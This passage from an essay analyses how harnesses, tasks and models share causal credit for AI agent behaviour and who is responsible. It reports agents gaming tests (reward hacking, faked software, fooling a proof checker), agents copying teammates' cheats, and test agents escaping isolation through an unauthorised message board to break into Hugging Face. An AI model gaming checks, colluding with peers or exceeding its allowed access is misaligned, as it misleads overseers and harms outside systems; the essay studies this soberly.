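Much of the disagreement comes from which models were compared. As Lewontin argued about genes and environments, a cause's share of the variance depends on what else varies, so differences between three nearly equal models can explain little of it. In the medical experiment, Wang and colleagues tested how well models found facts in patient histories. The ratio of the variance across harnesses to the variance across models was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only the three main ones, although the tasks and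 harnesses were the same.

Inkling has a similar influence on Dan and colleagues' results. Without it, the model's share of the variance between combinations falls from about 80% to about a third. The remaining differences are mostly around one point, and each score has a standard error of 0.6 to 1.4 points, so they are too small to support strong conclusions about the model's share.

The studies also used different harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues started from a deliberately bare one, while Dan and colleagues compared three that programmers already use. Developers have presumably fixed the worst faults in all three, which would make their effects more similar.

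Some tasks also leave more room for a harness to help. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares two of the same harnesses on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark on which models do much worse. Replacing mini-swe-agent with OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, the same replacement raised scores by at most 1.7 points. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solved over 95% of the tasks there, so no harness could have raised their scores by 7 points. The two experiments used different models, though, so the tasks may not be the whole explanation.

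Faulty tests can also exaggerate the effect of a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points on the original SWE-Bench Pro when Claude Code replaced a standard harness. Dan and colleagues later had to repair or discard 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. One leading model with internet access had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. A harness that made such copying easier would have raised a model's score without helping it to program, though there is no evidence that this explains the gain for Claude Opus 4.5.

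Chance matters most in small experiments. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested three models with four harnesses on 15 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They ran each combination once. GPT-4o solved ten tasks with one harness and six with another. But when they reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11.

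A difference of four tasks is still too small to be convincing. GPT-4o did better on six tasks with the first harness and on two with the second. If the harness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. The second harness, with which GPT-4o solved six tasks in all, was also the worst for the other two models, which is some evidence that it really was worse. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues sensibly present these results as estimates, not as proof of an effect.

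Running more tasks would reduce this kind of noise, but it wouldn't show how a model performs with harnesses that nobody tried. Hardy and colleagues estimate how reliably each of nine benchmarks ranks models when the ranking is meant to hold for other harnesses too. On their scale from 0 to 1, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise this reliability by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. When they pooled data from all nine, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses, they could not tell whether models or harnesses caused more of the overall variation. This seems the right conclusion about agents in general, although some specific comparisons have clear answers.

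### Non-trivial causal spread and background conditions

A large effect from replacing the harness counts as non-trivial causal spread only if the harness accounts for a distinctive feature of what the agent did, and doesn't merely keep the agent running.

The clearest example is ComtradeBench, an earlier test that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues re-examined. The agent must collect trade records, page by page, from a simulated service that sometimes fails or returns the same record twice. In the original version, the harness retried after failures, turned the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted identical, perfect records in all five runs. The researchers then left these jobs to the models. Four of the models still scored perfectly, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.

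The records are distinctive in having no duplicates, but in the original version the harness prevented them, not the models. On the original leaderboard, a simple script without a language model scored 96.8, slightly below the 97.5 of two leading models.

The controlled experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues mixes both kinds of cause. Retrying a tool after a network failure is a background condition, because it lets the work continue without affecting what a correct repair looks like. The full harness's checks, however, could reveal that a repair had fixed one fault but broken something else, and the model could then correct it before submitting. In those cases the checks help explain why the repair was right, although the model still had to write it. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points include both effects, so they do not measure non-trivial causal spread alone.

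Many of the differences in the medical experiment look like background conditions. For the calculations and the patient histories, Wang and colleagues compared how often agents gave any answer with how well they scored on questions they answered with every harness. Answer rates differed by up to 0.54 between harnesses, but scores on those shared questions usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. The harness mostly affected whether agents answered, and had much less effect on whether their answers were correct. But the shared questions may have been easier than the rest, which would hide some of the harness's effect on correctness.

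A background condition can still have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues turned off the summarising of old text, the history became too long for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 67 of 72 runs on the website tasks, and its average score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. An agent that runs out of room can't finish, whatever it was about to do. This explains the failures well, but explains little about how the agent chose its actions when it succeeded. Summarising would be a better example of non-trivial causal spread if the summaries had changed which facts the agent acted on.

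All three harnesses in the experiment by Dan and colleagues let the model run commands and change files, without which it could not have repaired anything. Because every harness provided these abilities, they contributed nothing to the variance. The small share of variance due to the choice of harness therefore doesn't show that the harnesses did little.

The gap between 68% and 34% is harder to classify, because the comparison replaced one entire harness with another. The second harness might have cut off runs that were going well or led the model to write worse repairs, and either would produce the same scores.

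### What success rates leave out

Two agents can solve the same number of tasks but behave quite differently. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) examines the commands that agents use. With one generic harness, GPT-5.5 almost never used the editing tool it had been given, and mostly changed files by writing small Python programs. With the Codex harness, it used the editing tool regularly. Someone who watched it with only one of these harnesses might attribute to the model alone a behaviour that came from the model and harness together.

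Agents with the same success rate may also solve different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the harness than with the model. A harness could therefore make an agent better at some tasks and worse at others without changing its average, so comparing averages would hide the harness's effect.

Agents also differ in how their runs end. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four harnesses with each of four models on up to six benchmarks and recorded whether each run ended normally with a result the test could grade. Some runs ended normally without solving the task, and others ended abnormally but still earned credit. For a given model, the harness with the best scores was not always the one whose runs most often ended normally with a gradable result, which matters to anyone who has to clean up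 after unfinished runs.

A success rate also doesn't show how an agent succeeded. When Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, some agents could not download software they needed, and a few made fake versions of it. These repairs passed the test on the agent's own copy of the system but failed on a clean one. The old grading would have counted the fakes as successes, so a harness that made them easier to produce would have looked better.

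## Attributing what an artificial agent does

When an agent fakes a missing piece of software to pass a test, people may say that the model is dishonest, that the test encouraged cheating, or that the company running the agent was careless. These claims could all be true. Calling the model dishonest attributes the fake to a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Blaming the test attributes it to the situation. Blaming the company is a claim about responsibility, meaning who has to answer for what happened.

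### Varying the model and varying the situation

We can separate the effects of a model's disposition from those of its situation by testing one model in several situations and several models in one situation, as researchers do when they compare harnesses. If a model cheats in every situation and other models don't, the best explanation is that model's disposition. If every model cheats in one situation and none does elsewhere, the best explanation is the situation.

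Most results will fall between attributing the behaviour entirely to the agent and attributing it entirely to the environment, because dispositions depend on circumstances. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, and sand doesn't dissolve in water. It would be odd to ask whether the sugar or the water really caused the dissolving, but we can still use these comparisons to predict where it will happen.

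A single episode can't show whether an agent's good behaviour comes from a lasting disposition. Suppose an agent reports a faulty test instead of cheating. It may tend to follow rules, but it may also have failed to find a way to cheat, or have followed the rules only because the prompt suggested that someone was checking. Zare (2026) argues more generally in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that the same output can come from different internal organisations. Good outputs are therefore weak evidence of a lasting disposition until researchers have changed the system or its circumstances and checked whether the good behaviour continues.

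Agents that share a model can also behave differently in the same experiment. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove mathematical statements and could read one another's accepted proofs. One agent found a way to fool the program that checked the proofs, and others copied it. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). Someone who had watched only one agent might have concluded that the model was dishonest or unusually scrupulous, depending on which one it was.

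### Cheating among teammates

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) makes both kinds of comparison in 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and tests it could run. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

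Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a file showing their teammates' previous submissions, with code that had passed the tests labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures may exaggerate the effect. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on than others, and an agent whose teammates had cheated was likely to be working on one of those. Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by choosing what the file contained. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated in one such experiment, which used three models.

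| | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

A single accepted cheat made each model far more likely to cheat, although its weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. But the models behaved differently from one another when given the same file. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that Vaid tested separately, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where the file contained an accepted cheat.

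Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of influence than the table, because Vaid controlled where the planted cheater was but not which other agents had cheating neighbours. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, as all 3,055 submissions in the networks were honest on a second problem.

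### What the agents were disposed to do

One interpretation of these results is that the setting is to blame for the cheating. A single entry in a file raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%, and the effect mostly disappeared when the text was removed. In one experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat accepted. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agents' notes, 39% cheated. So most of what carried over was in the context window, and we might expect better checks on the code to prevent the cheating.

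The other reading is that some models are disposed to imitate their teammates. An accepted cheat in the file isn't enough to explain the behaviour, because it had no such effect on Claude Opus 5.5. A model can have this disposition even if it shows only when teammates are present, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry.

Each reading answers a different question. The file explains why one GPT-4.1 agent cheated when another GPT-4.1 agent did not, and the model explains why GPT-4.1 cheated where Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The readings also lead to different predictions about other situations. If the setting is the main cause, the cheating should stop when there is no faulty test and no automatic check that rewards passing it. If the models are disposed to imitate, they should also copy teammates' misconduct in other kinds of work, under other rules.

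We don't yet know which of these would happen, because every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test. There is some reason to expect the results to vary. In a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. These were different versions from the models Vaid tested, but the study makes it risky to infer from Vaid's results that Anthropic's models generally resist the influence of teammates who cheat.

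"Imitation" may also be the wrong name for the disposition. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had nobody to imitate. When agents had teammates but were not told this and found the file empty, only 4 of 68 cheated. Agents also rarely imitated honesty. When an honest teammate left a note in the file explaining why it had stopped, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

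Warnings in the team's chat worked better, but mainly when the cheat had no label. After a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one labelled "accepted". These agents seem to have responded more to what the system would accept than to what their teammates were doing.

Acceptance can't be the whole explanation either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed work then cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both gives permission and supplies a method; a rejected cheat still supplies the method.

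To tell whether an agent is imitating its teammates or only trying to get its code accepted, researchers could plant accepted work that breaks a rule for no benefit, such as a ban on a particular variable name. An imitator might well copy the violation, but an agent disposed only to get its code accepted would have no reason to.

### How people assign causality and blame

Knowing why an agent cheated doesn't tell us who should answer for it. Courts often rely on common sense when they decide what caused a harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied people's intuitions about this in five experiments with British and American participants. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts and customers lost money. They then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several measures, including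 how far each had caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

In the second experiment, between 50 and 60 people read each of three versions of the story. These are the average ratings.

| | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
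| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People rated the user as the greater cause when the user had ordered the crime, even though the AI carried it out. They thought the loss was about equally likely to have happened without the user as without the AI, so their causal ratings reflected more than how much difference each had made. Carro and Lagnado think people were responding to autonomy, since an AI that carries out an explicit order seems to have little choice. But this explanation fits the last two rows less well. The AI was much more autonomous when it chose its own goal, and the ratings hardly changed.

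When the roles were reversed and an AI ordered a human to hack the accounts, people rated the human who obeyed as the greater cause. So when the order named the crime, people held the human more responsible than the AI, whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

Two further experiments added causes to the story. One introduced the company that developed the AI, which had either ignored a warning from its own tests or failed to run them. People rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less causal than before, especially when the user had asked only for money. The AI's ratings were largely unchanged.

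The other experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, people rated the tool 78 for causality and the model 69, although the model had directed the tool step by step. Their rating for the user fell from 51 to 25.

The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so people didn't need to lower the user's rating, and the user had made the same request in both versions. The longer description may have made the machine's part more vivid, and people were rating a short invented story, not deciding a real case. Still, this is a reason to be wary of intuitions about complicated systems, because someone could make a user look less responsible just by describing the software in more detail.

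### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had intended the agents to work in isolation. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from another research group, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

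Usually these agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and came across the board while looking for a way to cheat. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives evidence for attributing the agents' behaviour to their setting. The company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. The agents were also running without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model would compromise computer systems during such an evaluation, and found that this tendency could fall more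 than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

There is also evidence that the agents were disposed to behave this way. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and probing for hidden files became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and training had reinforced some of this probing. In a later analysis, Redwood Research suggested that training agents to work for other agents may have taught them to comply with their peers and copy them, even when the peers were misbehaving. But some agents that read the message board refused to take part.

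The attack doesn't show how strongly the agents influenced one another, because the agents on the board were not a fair sample. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. This makes it hard to tell how much contagion explains METR's finding that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. Vaid, by contrast, could choose which agents saw a cheat. METR's investigators also couldn't run the main model themselves, so they couldn't test it in other settings.

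### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on either claim.

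OpenAI had described "dangerous actions that no human directed" in its own account of the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that a company spokesperson responded to the suit by saying the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The spokesperson added that the company took the problem seriously and had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it.

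These positions conflict less than they seem to. If a zookeeper leaves a cage open and the lion escapes and hurts someone, no human has directed the lion, but the keeper could easily have foreseen what it would do. The lion's disposition and the open cage both help explain the injury, and the keeper is responsible for it because keeping lions away from visitors is the keeper's job.

OpenAI is more closely involved than the keeper because it also shaped the models' dispositions. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the company sometimes trains its models among other agents and encourages them to achieve objectives together. So whether we attribute the attack mainly to the models or mainly to the test, we can trace it back to OpenAI's choices.

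### Whether more causes mean less responsibility

Someone might still think that OpenAI is less responsible because the attack had so many causes. The argument would go like this:

1. A party's responsibility for an outcome depends on its share of the causes.
2. Causal spread shows that the outcome had more causes than people had thought.
3. So each party's share, and therefore its responsibility, is smaller than people had thought.

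The first premise is the problem. As Lewontin argued about genes and environments, interacting causes don't have shares that add up to a whole. Even when we can count the people at fault, adding another doesn't necessarily excuse the rest. For example, if a second keeper had left the zoo's outer gate open, the first would still have been just as careless about the cage.

Dividing a sum of money is different, because if several parties split a fixed loss, each pays less. But some legal penalties are not divided. According to IBTimes UK, California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so adding a defendant would not reduce what the others owed.

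A stronger reply is that people who arrange an agent's environment are also among the causes of what it does. Outside the models, the causes of the attack included impossible tasks, missing safeguards and a software service that the agents shared. OpenAI had chosen the test, left out the safeguards and set up the service. Here, causal spread gives us more reason to hold the company responsible, because it directs attention from the model to the people who decided how to run it.

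However, being one of the causes of an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it. The people who designed the test accidentally included impossible tasks, and Hugging Face's own software had flaws that the agents exploited, but hardly anyone would blame either of them as much as they would blame OpenAI. Responsibility also depends on what someone could have foreseen and prevented, and on what it was their job to prevent. The suit is therefore right to focus on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack.

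The evidence on that is mixed but seems to favour the state. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, if it had been running on these tests. However, the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American, called the testing "totally normal", which suggests that OpenAI was not unusually careless. But Saxe also thinks models have become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems, which makes past practice a poor guide to what is safe.

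OpenAI could also say that it had little control over the details. It did not choose which computers the agents would attack, and the messages on the board had much more fine-grained influence over that. The company's role was more like that of the radio's power switch than its tuning dial, so the locus of control lay largely among the agents. But responsibility needn't follow causal specificity, because someone who controls only the switch can still be responsible for leaving the radio on.

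The argument from many causes is more persuasive when different parties supply the model, the harness and the task. Suppose one company sells a model that rarely cheats when it works alone. A second company's harness shows agents their teammates' work and labels whatever passes the tests as accepted. A customer then mistakenly gives the agents a problem with a faulty test. Nearly all the agents might cheat, even though each party might have acted reasonably given what it knew. If nobody could have foreseen this, perhaps nobody is much to blame, but that would be because of their ignorance, not the number of causes. Vaid has now published results for this exact combination, so companies that sell models and harnesses will find it harder to claim ignorance.
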